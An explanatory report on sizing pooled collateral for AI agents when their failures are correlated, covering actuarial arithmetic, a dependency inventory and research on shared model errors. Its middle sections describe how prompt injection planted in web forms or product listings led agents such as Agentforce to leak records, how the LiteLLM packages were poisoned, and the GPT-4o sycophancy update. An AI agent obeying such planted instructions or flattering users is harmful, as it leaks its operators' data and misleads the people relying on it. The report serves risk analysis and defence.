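# Correlated failures among AI agents and the limits of pooled collateral

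## How pooled collateral works and why it assumes independent losses

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that takes instructions in ordinary language, makes a plan and carries it out with little or no human supervision. Agents now place orders, move money, edit code and change databases for their operators, the people and firms that run them. Some of these actions go wrong and cost somebody money. Pooled collateral is one way to ensure that there is money to repay that person. Many agents, or their operators, share one fund, which pays when any of them causes a loss. The fund can be far smaller than its members' total possible losses, provided that they seldom fail together. Agents that run on the same model or depend on the same software may well fail together, which makes it hard to work out how large the fund should be.

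### What an agent's collateral is for

Collateral, also called a stake or a bond, means assets that an agent or its operator locks up in advance and will forfeit or pay out if the agent causes a loss. It compensates the victim, and the prospect of losing it discourages the operator from causing harm.

Without collateral, a victim can count on little compensation. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that the business terms OpenAI and Anthropic issued in 2025 cap the companies' liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. When Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database that year, the company's chief executive publicly promised a refund, but he had no obligation to offer one.

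Deterrence works through slashing, the automatic confiscation of part or all of a stake after a proven breach or fault. Collateral also screens out risky work before it starts. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,000 jobs in which an agent handled a customer's money and an underwriter (a party that takes on a risk for a fee) demanded more collateral for riskier jobs. Some operators declined to post the collateral, so their jobs did not run, which prevented roughly 15–20% of the failures. That figure follows largely from the simulation's assumption that an operator's willingness to post falls from 90% to 10% as the demand rises towards the full value of the job, so it is not an estimate of how many failures collateral would prevent in a real market.

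Locking up collateral is costly, however, because the operator could have lent the money out or traded with it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a theoretical study of staking in agent markets, finds that how well a stake deters cheating depends on this cost as well as on the stake's size, because a higher cost reduces what honest work earns and makes cheating more attractive by comparison. This is a good reason to keep collateral small.

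The cautious alternative is to have every operator cover its own worst case. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a protocol that does this. An operator may start a new action only if its locked bond covers all its open exposure plus the largest payout the new action could require. In tests on simulated database failures, bonds cut uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and local recovery alone. Bonds of that size require no assumption about which agents fail or when. They would cover every payout even if all agents failed at once, as long as the bonds had kept their value, but they leave a lot of money idle.

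### Three kinds of pool

A pool is a common fund that pays any member's loss. The money can come from shared stakes, a mutual or a commercial insurer.

With shared stakes, members lock assets into one account, often a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that holds and releases money by fixed rules), and a proven failure by any member draws on it. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues built a similar system for individual agent providers. A provider registers a promise, such as that its email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. It sets a payout, say 0.1 ether (a cryptocurrency), and deposits a reserve, say 1 ether. A user who finds a breach files a claim, an independent verifier checks the agent's logs, and the contract pays. The initial deposit need only cover one payout, however many users the provider serves. A reserve of 1 ether covers ten claims, paid in order of filing, and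 the eleventh claimant must wait for new deposits. The reserve is in effect a pool covering all of the provider's sessions, every one of which runs that provider's agent. The researchers say they have not modelled how large the reserve should be.

The members of a mutual own its fund, so they bear the losses of a bad year through higher contributions or smaller payouts, with no outside shareholders to absorb them. In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze (2026) proposes industry-specific mutuals for AI agents, modelled on the Protection and Indemnity Clubs, which have insured shipowners since 1855. Afroze argues that bringing together those exposed to similar risks encourages strong safety practices. Similar members can judge one another's precautions, but they are also more likely to share a weakness. Nuclear power offers a later precedent. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout,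 Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that American reactor operators collectively cover about $13 billion of losses above roughly $500 million of ordinary insurance.

A commercial insurer pools its customers' losses and backs them with its own capital. It collects premiums, sets aside reserves for the claims it expects, and holds additional money, called risk capital, for years when claims are higher than expected. According to Trout and colleagues, regulators typically base the amount of risk capital on a 1-in-200-year loss, which has a 0.5% probability in any given year. The same standard can be used for a mutual or a pool of stakes.

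### Why a pool can be smaller than the losses it covers

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss, and none can cause more than one. Without a pool, each operator must lock up $100,000 to guarantee that every victim is paid, for a total of $100 million. Yet in an average year the agents will cause only about ten losses, worth $1 million.

If failures are independent, meaning that one agent's failure makes no other agent's failure more or less likely, the number of failures per year follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.1. There are 18 or fewer failures in 99.3% of years, just short of the 99.5% target, and 19 or fewer in 99.7%, so a fund of $1.9 million meets the target. Each member's share is $1,900, less than a fiftieth of the individual bond.

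The saving comes from the law of large numbers: the average of many independent losses settles close to its expected value. The arithmetic is short. One agent's yearly loss has a mean of $1,000 and a standard deviation, call it s, of about $9,950. For independent losses the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the total loss of N agents has a variance of N × s² and a standard deviation of √N × s. Dividing by N gives the spread of the average loss per agent:

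s / √N

The spread is about $315 for 1,000 agents and about $31 for 100,000. As it narrows, the collateral each member needs falls towards the expected loss of $1,000. Any less would leave the fund short in an ordinary year.

| Agents in the pool | Failures the fund must cover to be safe in 99.5% of years | Collateral per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $100,000 |
| 10 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 100 | 4 | $4,000 |
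| 1,000 | 19 | $1,900 |
| 10,000 | 127 | $1,270 |
| 100,000 | 1,082 | about $1,080 |

Poolability is how much adding members lowers the collateral needed per member at a fixed level of safety. It is high at the top of the table, where going from one agent to ten saves each operator $90,000, and very low at the bottom, where adding another 90,000 members saves each operator less than $200.

The fund pays out about $1,000 of each agent's $1,900 in an average year, so members must top it up. The $1,900 also compensates victims far better than it deters operators. An operator whose agent does $100,000 of damage, and who forfeits only its share of the pool, loses about two cents for every dollar of harm. Insurers have long addressed this problem with a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the customer pays. A pool of agents could do the same by taking the offender's own, larger stake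 before using the common money, though every dollar of that stake reduces the savings from pooling.

### Measuring a bad year

The $1.9 million fund corresponds to the pool's value at risk (VaR), a standard measure of the loss that a pool has only a small stated probability of exceeding, here 0.5% a year. VaR doesn't measure how large losses are beyond that threshold. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, here the worst 0.5%. For the 1,000 independent agents, ES is about 20.2 failures, or $2.02 million, only 6% above VaR. When losses exceed the fund, they usually do so by only one or two claims. The two figures are close because the failures are independent. If a pool's members share a serious weakness, its ES can be far above its VaR.

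Some proposals for insuring agents already include ES in the price. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, compute a premium from the expected loss, a percentage margin on that loss, and a charge proportional to the ES (which they call conditional value at risk) of the worst 5% of cases.

Even when losses are independent, an underwriter needs to charge somewhat more than the expected loss. In the simulation in *Quantifying Trust*, an underwriter that charged exactly the expected loss ended with a $1,412 deficit, while one that charged 10% more ended with a $3,419 surplus. That margin was enough to cover bad luck, but the simulation drew each job's outcome separately, so no two jobs ever failed for the same reason. The result therefore doesn't show how an underwriter would fare if a shared fault caused many jobs to fail.

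### Where independence enters, and what it does not cover

Adding up the agents' individual variances to get the variance of the total loss assumes that losses are independent. If losses tend to occur together, the variance of the total contains an extra term for every pair of agents. A pool of 1,000 agents has 499,500 pairs, so even a weak correlation within each pair can add more variance than all the individual variances combined.

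An idiosyncratic loss has a cause specific to one agent and independent of the others, such as an operator mistyping a spending limit. A common-mode failure occurs when several agents fail from one shared cause, such as a faulty update to the model they all run on. Trout and colleagues compare this with human employees, who also fall for fraudulent emails but can't all be changed at once by a single update. Pooling handles idiosyncratic losses very well, but when a common-mode failure reaches every member, each additional member adds a claim as well as a contribution.

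Independence of losses is only one of the conditions that make a risk insurable, and people often confuse them. Much of the literature starts from a list Baruch Berliner drew up in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, apply nine such criteria to generative AI, including the randomness of the loss, its maximum and average size, and the gap between what the insurer and the customer know. They warn that AI losses are more correlated than insurers' models have traditionally assumed and can spread quickly across customers. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, shorten the list to six and make independence of losses a separate criterion. Two of the remaining conditions matter especially for sizing a pool.

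Losses must also be finite and possible to estimate, even when failures are independent. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents in the running example instead has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss per agent is still $1,000, but the fund must now be able to pay one $10 million claim, which raises collateral from $1,900 to $10,000 per agent. If losses are rarer and larger still, pooling can lose its benefit because a single claim far exceeds all the contributions combined. If nobody can put an upper limit on the harm, the required collateral can't be calculated. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore exclude leaked data and irreversible transfers from their protocol, whatever cap a contract might state.

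Pooled collateral also requires that the insured not control the loss. Insurers call the milder form of this problem moral hazard: people take less care once somebody else pays. With AI agents, an operator could cause the loss deliberately. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues concede that a provider who finds a reliable way to make its own agent break a promise could do so in its own sessions and drain the reserve into its own wallet before real users file their claims. They call this a one-shot attack, since the empty reserve is public and ruins the provider's reputation. In a pool with many operators, the stolen money would belong to the other members, and an operator who cares little about its reputation would have less to lose.

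A risk can pass both of these tests and still not be independent. Suppose a model supplier ships a defective update and 500 careful operators each lose $100,000. Every loss is accidental and has a known ceiling, but the pool, designed to cover nineteen such losses, goes bankrupt. Leung and colleagues cite an executive at the insurance broker Aon who similarly said that insurers may be able to absorb one very large AI loss but cannot readily price an upstream mistake that hits many customers at once.

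### How much dependence a pool can absorb

No real pool has perfectly independent losses. Motor insurance remains viable even though one icy morning can cause many accidents. Trout and colleagues therefore treat insurability as a matter of degree. They expect pooling to work for the many firms that build on or deploy other companies' models, if insurers use exclusions and limits to contain shared losses.

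Some kinds of dependence add little to the collateral that a large pool needs. Suppose the 1,000 agents form 100 groups of ten, perhaps because each group has one operator, and each group always fails as a whole but independently of the others. The pool then behaves like one with 100 members. It must cover four group failures, or forty agents, so collateral roughly doubles to $4,000 per agent. That amount falls as the pool grows, and 100,000 agents in groups of ten need only about $1,270 each.

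Growth does not cure a cause that reaches a fixed share of the members however many there are. Xu and colleagues give the limiting case. Let there be a probability q that a common event, such as a failed model update, replaces every agent's ordinary loss with a systemic one. As the pool grows, the variance of the average loss shrinks only to

q × (1 − q) × (average systemic loss − average ordinary loss)²

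The number of agents does not appear in this expression, so adding agents does not reduce the variance. If a faulty update disabled one agent in ten, a pool of 1,000 would face 100 claims with enough collateral to pay 19. A pool of 100,000, which holds less collateral per agent, would face 10,000 claims with enough to pay 1,082. The larger pool looked more efficient when failures were independent, but here it would cover about 11% of its claims, compared with 19% for the smaller pool.

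## Listing what the agents in a pool share

Whoever sizes a fund must know which members a single faulty update would reach. This requires listing, for each agent, every dependency that other members might share.

Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the chance that one event produces claims on many policies at once. Insurers map this risk for storms and earthquakes, but location is of little use for AI. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a warning from Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at the same time. Sorting members by what their agents do doesn't solve the problem either. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), researchers at the European Central Bank found that the same AI technology can expose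 financial firms to shared risks even when the firms use it for different tasks. For example, a trading agent and a customer-service agent may run on the same model and the same servers.

### What to record for each agent

| Entry | What to record | How it can link members |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact dated version, or the general name that the vendor can point at a new version | One update changes every agent that uses the general name |
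| Serving provider | The company whose computers run the model, often not its developer | A breach or outage reaches users of several models |
| Cloud | Company and region | A regional outage stops agents that have nothing else in common |
| Agent framework | The software that turns the model's output into actions, with its version | A bug produces the same wrong action everywhere |
| Packages | All installed software components, including those that other components bring in, and the rule for accepting new versions | A poisoned release reaches everyone who installs it automatically |
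| Tools | Outside services the agent can operate, such as payment and email systems | One wrong setting by the service's owner affects all its users |
| Protocols | The standards by which agents and tools exchange messages | Software that follows a flawed standard contains the flaw |
| Data sources | Price feeds, search engines, shared documents | One false price leads to many bad trades |
| System prompt | The agent's standing instructions, and any template behind them | Copies of a template have the same gaps |
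| Credentials | The keys and passwords the agent holds, who issued them and what they allow | A thief who robs the issuer can act as any member |
| Governing law | The law that binds the operator, its customers and the model's vendor | One ruling or order changes what many members owe or may use |

For each entry, the pool should record how quickly a change reaches the agent, whether the operator has a substitute ready, and the most the pool could owe if the agent failed. The pool needs that maximum because 50 agents with $1 million limits could cost it more than 400 agents with $10,000 limits.

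Operators can't fill in all of this from memory, because packages install other packages, most of which an operator may never have heard of. The pool should ask for a list that software generates from what is on the machine, and ask for a new one whenever the agent changes.

Trout and colleagues propose similar questions for the whole market, such as what share of agents rely on the same model providers, clouds, tool interfaces and data sources. They would also track the age of the models in use and the share of agents that meet a recognised safety standard. They report that nobody collects these figures systematically. A pool can collect such information more easily than a market researcher can, because it can refuse members who won't disclose it.

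### Finding the entries that many agents share

Once the table is full, the pool sorts each column, counts the agents with the same entry, and adds up what it could owe if all of them failed. Suppose 450 of the 1,000 agents in the running example use one vendor's model. Of these, 300 call it by a general name and 150 by a fixed, dated version. A bad update can reach the first 300, so at $100,000 each it could cost the pool at most $30 million. An outage at the vendor can reach all 450, for at most $45 million. Actual losses would usually be lower because few faults make every exposed agent cause a loss. The pool has to estimate the proportion that would cause one separately.

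Entries with different names in the first column may refer to the same model, because cloud companies resell other firms' models and software vendors build products on models they don't mention.

Suppliers also have suppliers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two thefts from Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers. In the second, the thieves reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider that hosted them. Fireworks said that the first breach affected a limited number of accounts, but Notion, which makes workplace software, had to announce that the breaches had affected some of its own customers. An operator that listed only Notion would have missed both Fireworks and the cloud provider that Fireworks used.

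Market figures give a rough idea of how much overlap to expect before the inventory is complete. Trout and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models for over 80% of deployments, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in these risks seeming serious and manageable. The 80% figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Trout and colleagues call it a share of deployments in one place and a share of the market in another, and these can differ a good deal because a few large customers may account for much of the spending.

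If three providers serve 80% of agents, the largest serves at least 26.7%, or 267 agents in a pool of 1,000 that resembles the market. Claims from ten of those agents, fewer than 4%, would overdraw the fund when added to an average year's ordinary failures. A mutual for a single trade could easily be more concentrated than the market.

### Model updates and latent behaviour

Trout and colleagues divide the causes of accumulation into three types. A single point of failure is one supplier or component that many agents depend on. A correlation risk is an outside trigger, such as a court ruling, that raises losses across otherwise independent deployments. A systemic risk comes from how agents interact, so it can't be found by listing the parts they share.

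Model providers are single points of failure under this scheme. When a vendor changes the model behind a general name, every agent that calls the name immediately behaves differently, without any action by its operator. Agents whose work involves the changed behaviour then start making the same mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, more flattering and agreeable. Trout and colleagues report that the company reversed it a week later, after many people found the model sycophantic, to the point of reinforcing users' delusions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The harm was mostly to people in conversation, but the same tendency could cause financial losses for every operator using the model to approve invoices, because their agents would all approve more bad requests at the same time.

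A latent behaviour has been in the model since its release and appears only under certain conditions, such as when prices fall by a fifth in an hour. All the agents on that model meet those conditions at the same time. There is no update to reverse, and going back to an earlier version may not help if it has the same flaw. The trouble can also start without a flaw. Trout and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities changed the risks for everybody, including firms that never used it.

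They also mention two things that limit the damage. Each provider sells several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep another provider's model ready as a backup. The backup works well in an outage, because software can detect that a model has stopped responding and switch to the other one. A model that gives fluent, wrong answers doesn't trigger the switch. The inventory should therefore record what triggers the switch as well as the name of the backup.

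### Planted instructions and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. A prompt injection is text, hidden in something an agent reads, that the model treats as an instruction. Injection is probably the larger worry for a pool, because an attacker only has to find wording that works on one agent and put it where many will read it, such as in a product listing. Each agent then carries out the instruction with its own operator's authority and causes a separate loss.

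Leung and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it in 2025 and said that no customers were affected. A related flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building business agents, could leak confidential customer records. Noma, the security firm that found it in July 2025, hid instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, it sent records to an outside address. Salesforce blocked this route about six weeks later by restricting the addresses its agents could send data to.

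Trout and colleagues write that the flaw affected all Agentforce agents, although Noma's method worked only where the operator had switched on that type of web form. A pool that recorded only "Agentforce" would have overstated the number of members at risk. Leung and colleagues suggest a better count, based on a test from the programmer Simon Willison, who warns against combining private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world in one agent. An agent with all three, whoever made it, is open to data theft through prompt injection.

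Researchers have also demonstrated jailbreaks that work on many models and ways to poison training data that several developers use. Trout and colleagues know of no such universal attack that persisted or caused a major loss. The benefit of diversifying a pool across vendors depends heavily on how well an attack on one vendor's model works on another's.

### Poisoned packages

Real attacks through software packages have already happened. In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported that an unofficial package for connecting agents to Postmark, an email service, had begun secretly copying every message to its developer. That package had only about 1,500 downloads a week. Six months later, attackers compromised a far more popular one.

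LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call more than 100 language models in a single format. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain that their company's release system installed Trivy, an outside security scanner, without fixing the version, and so ran a copy that attackers had compromised. The scanner ran in the same environment as the rest of the release system, which included the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March 2026 the attackers used those passwords to put two malicious versions on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install packages.

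According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, users and their automated systems downloaded the two compromised versions 46,996 times in the 46 minutes before PyPI blocked them. One version ran whenever Python started, even during installation, and copied passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The other copied them only on machines that loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. A mistake by the attackers probably kept the numbers down. The version that ran when Python started also launched copies of itself without limit, and the overload alerted people.

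Whether the attack reached a firm that used LiteLLM depended on how the firm installed it. FutureSearch found 2,337 other packages that depended directly on LiteLLM. Of these, 2,054, or 88%, would have accepted a malicious version, most of them because they set no upper limit on the version number. The other 12% either named a safe version or ruled out the new ones. Firms with a lock file, which fixes the exact version of every package, were also safe unless they regenerated it during those 46 minutes. The table should therefore include each member's rule for accepting new versions, since the attack could have reached one member with "LiteLLM" in its inventory and missed another.

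Estimates of the damage are rough and measure only exposure. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK of 2,500 affected organisations and over 430,000 automated build systems. CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent checking. Download counts are no substitute, since one firm's build system may install the same package many times a day.

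LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean release from a rebuilt system on 30 March, six days after the attack. The exposure continued, because a stolen key works until its owner cancels it. An uncancelled key later led to a second attack on the company. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces that attack to 27 May, when a master key to one of the company's internal tools went into a public file. Staff removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to gain full control of the company's code, and on 21 October published another malicious version.

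FutureSearch had argued in March that restricting uploads to one approved release process would have stopped the first attack, and LiteLLM had begun making that change. In October the attacker took over the release process. The malicious version went out at about 11:40 UTC. Staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, froze it on PyPI by 13:23 and removed the copies they distributed elsewhere by 14:20.

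Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by the cloud security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon cloud keys. Criminals use such keys to run AI services at the owner's expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote on 26 October.

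An attacker may steal keys within an hour but use them over weeks, against one firm at a time. The pool would then receive claims on different dates with different descriptions, and a claims handler could easily mistake them for unrelated losses. Matching each claim against the inventory is one way to notice their common cause.

LiteLLM also complicates the use of backups. Many operators install it to switch easily between model vendors, so an operator with two vendors in the first column of the table may reach both through it.

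### Tools, protocols and data

A protocol flaw spreads through software that works as intended, because every product that follows the standard correctly includes the flaw. No single company can then repair them all. Trout and colleagues give the example of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. They report no major loss from such a flaw so far. They also argue that rapid change in the industry helps, because developers rebuild much of their software every few months, which removes old weaknesses.

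The pool should distinguish a flaw in the standard from a flaw in a popular program that implements it. If the flaw is in the standard, the pool should assume that every member using the standard is at risk until that member installs a fix. If the flaw is in the program, a single developer can publish a repair, and the packages column will show which members need it.

Shared data can cause joint losses even when no agent is at fault. If a price feed reports $10 for an asset worth $100, every agent that trades on the feed will sell too cheaply. Using different models offers no protection unless some agents check a second source.

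### Outages and forced withdrawals

An outage at a cloud company or model provider stops many agents at the same time, but a stopped agent doesn't necessarily harm anyone. Whether the pool owes money depends on what the agent was doing and what the pool has promised. A research assistant that stops delays its operator's work by an afternoon, but a trading agent that stops after buying an asset and before selling the contract that offsets the risk may leave its customer with a large loss. The inventory should mark agents that can't safely stop partway through a task. Trout and colleagues add that the big cloud companies have a record of recovering quickly, while model providers have not yet established one.

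A withdrawal lasts longer and may come with no warning. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement, which gives the time. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) appeared later that evening. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) explains that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company suspended access for everybody. Officials feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models. In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and by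 1 July both models were available again to their usual users.

Operators far from Washington lost a model because of an order under American law, which is why the table includes the law that binds the vendor. The episode was only a mild test, because Fable had been on general release for less than a week and few businesses can have come to depend on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

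If the order had covered a model that thousands of firms had used for a year, the first losses would have come from interrupted work. More losses might have followed as operators moved their agents to a substitute over one weekend, with instructions written for a different model and no time to test them. Vendors cause the same problem more slowly when they retire old models, but they usually give notice.

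### Court rulings

A change in the law can cause joint losses without any agent behaving differently. Suppose operators rely on contract terms that make customers bear the cost of an agent's mistaken quotations, and an appeal court rules that such terms are void. Every operator under that court's authority becomes liable for its agent's mistakes, possibly including those from earlier years, even if the agents run on different models from different vendors.

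Trout and colleagues recall that American liability insurers nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because legal doctrine shifted in ways they had not foreseen. Appeals take months or years, so a pool that follows them can raise contributions before a decision, but it can't charge more for past years. The last column of the inventory should therefore cover past activity as well as current members, at least for as long as old claims remain possible.

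### How well the three labels work

Real incidents can fit more than one of the labels that Trout and colleagues propose. They class the Agentforce flaw as a single point of failure because one company's product was at fault, but the attack used prompt injection, and they list contagious injections as a correlation risk. The June withdrawal was a government action, which they also treat as correlation, but it took effect through a single provider. The March attack on LiteLLM passed through two single points of failure in a row, and an inventory that stopped at the first supplier would have shown only one.

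The labels are still useful because they indicate who can end the event. With a single point of failure, one company can often remove the fault for everybody. PyPI, for example, blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM in 46 minutes. With a correlation risk, there may be no company that can do this. Each operator must install its own fix or, after a court ruling, no fix exists. The event then has more time to produce claims.

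The labels also affect what an inventory can find. Single points of failure appear as repeated entries in a column. A jailbreak that works on every vendor's model would affect members even if their entries all differ, so the pool has to add it separately to the list of possible events. None of the labels indicates how many members an event would affect or how much they would lose. A pool can give an event two labels if it counts the potential claims only once.

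### What the incidents cost

No investigator or reporter has given a total for the losses from these agent incidents. Researchers found EchoLeak and the Agentforce flaw before attackers did, and nobody has reported a loss from either. The GPT-4o update and the June withdrawal reached everyone who used those models, but no wave of financial claims is known to have followed. The two attacks on LiteLLM come closest to the kind of event that would threaten a pool. Thieves took working keys from many firms at once, and in October they began testing the keys the same day. Any resulting bills went to the firms separately, and the firms have not published them.

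An example of a shared failure with a measured insured loss has to come from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its protective software, causing them to crash. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft. Many had to be repaired by hand, which took days. A bad model update could spread the same way, with one supplier sending it to all its customers before anyone notices the fault. Unlike a crashed computer, an agent running on a faulty model may keep spending money, which matters to a pool.

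Parametrix, a firm that monitors cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected insurance to pay only 10–20% of that. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated worldwide insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion. The insured share was small largely because customers paid deductibles, policy limits were low compared with the losses, and business interruption cover commonly began only after a waiting period of several hours. A pool that promised to pay every victim in full from the first dollar would have had none of these terms to reduce its payouts.

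## Measuring how far agents fail together

An inventory shows which members one fault could affect, but covering the failure of every exposed agent might take almost as much money as separate bonds. To justify a smaller sum, the pool's managers need to estimate how likely each shared cause is to occur in a given year and what fraction of members would then cause a loss.

### Where the estimates can come from

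Testing the agents is the easiest way to collect data on joint failures. The pool gives every member's agent the same tasks, marks each result as a pass or a failure, and counts how often two agents fail on the same task. This can produce thousands of results in days. But the test counts wrong answers rather than losses, and because all the answers date from the same week, the results can't show the effect of an update that makes every agent worse the next month.

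Red-team runs, in which testers deliberately attack agents, are closer to the failures that threaten a pool. Public contests supply many attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on one such contest and warns that entrants spread their effort unevenly and could adapt attacks that had worked on one model to others, which may inflate the measured overlap. A pool can avoid this by fixing its attacks in advance and trying each one equally often on every agent. But real attackers also adapt, so the inflated figure may better indicate how far agents would fail together under a determined attack.

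Incident logs record real losses, but they cover few years. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, ten years of records have a 90% chance of missing it. Even after ten years without such an event, the pool could rule out only a yearly chance above 26%, at 95% confidence.

Expert scenarios have to fill that gap. Specialists take a cause from the inventory, such as a defective update to the most popular model, and estimate how likely it is in a given year and how many agents would cause losses if it happened. The accumulation risks that Trout and colleagues list are a reasonable starting point. These estimates are opinions, and experts who have read the same incident reports may overlook the same things.

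### Pairwise correlation and the effective number of agents

Pairwise correlation measures how much more often two agents fail together than independent agents would. If each fails with probability p in a year, and both fail with probability j, the correlation is

(j − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

If two agents each fail with probability p and both fail with probability j, the correlation between their failures is 0 when they fail independently (j = p²) and 1 when they always fail together (j = p).

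Even a correlation as small as 0.086 can make joint failure much more likely. If two agents each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, both fail in about 0.095% of years, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. If one fails, the other has a 9.5% chance of failing in the same year.

In a large pool, the effect is severe. In a pool of N agents, an average pairwise correlation of r multiplies the variance of the total loss by 1 + (N − 1) × r, compared with independent losses. The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average loss would vary as much as the real pool's does:

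N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With 1,000 agents and a correlation r of 0.086, the effective number of independent agents is 1,000 / 86.9, or about 12. Having 100,000 agents makes almost no difference, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for panels of AI models that judge other models' work.

A pool can also estimate the effective number without examining pairs of agents, by comparing the variance of its total claims with the variance expected from independent agents. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) describes five models that each assessed the same software packages. Their combined responses had a variance of 1.17, compared with 0.38 for five independent models. This is about 3.1 times as high, so the five were worth 5 / 3.1, or about 1.6 independent models. Similarly,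 for 1,000 independent agents with a 1% yearly failure rate, the yearly number of claims has a variance of 9.9. If the observed variance were 99, the pool's failure rate would vary as much as that of 100 independent agents. Changes in membership or workload also raise the variance, so the pool must allow for them first.

The effective number describes only how much losses vary. Twelve independent agents with a 1% annual failure rate would have no failures in 89% of years, while a pool of 1,000 has some nearly every year.

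### How often language models err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers recorded on two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. For models from the same company, the rate was only 2.2 percentage points higher on Helm and 6.6 higher on Hugging Face, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for features such as shared architecture. More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies.

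A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A pool could use this kind of test to check its inventory and look for members whose differently named models have a common origin.

Two agents that pay the wrong suppliers cause two losses even if the suppliers differ, so counting only matching wrong answers would miss some of the losses a pool has to cover. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) distinguishes how often both models are wrong when at least one is from how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Most pools need only the first rate, but a pool of trading agents needs both, because agents that make the same mistaken trade can move the price against one another.

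Two very accurate models agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so a measure of shared failure has to adjust for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected overlap of 82%. If the actual overlap is 91%, it is halfway between chance and perfect overlap, for a score of (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refine this score into chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

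Newer studies report correlations that can be used directly in the effective-number formula. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another and checked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates and includes repeated answers from the same model.

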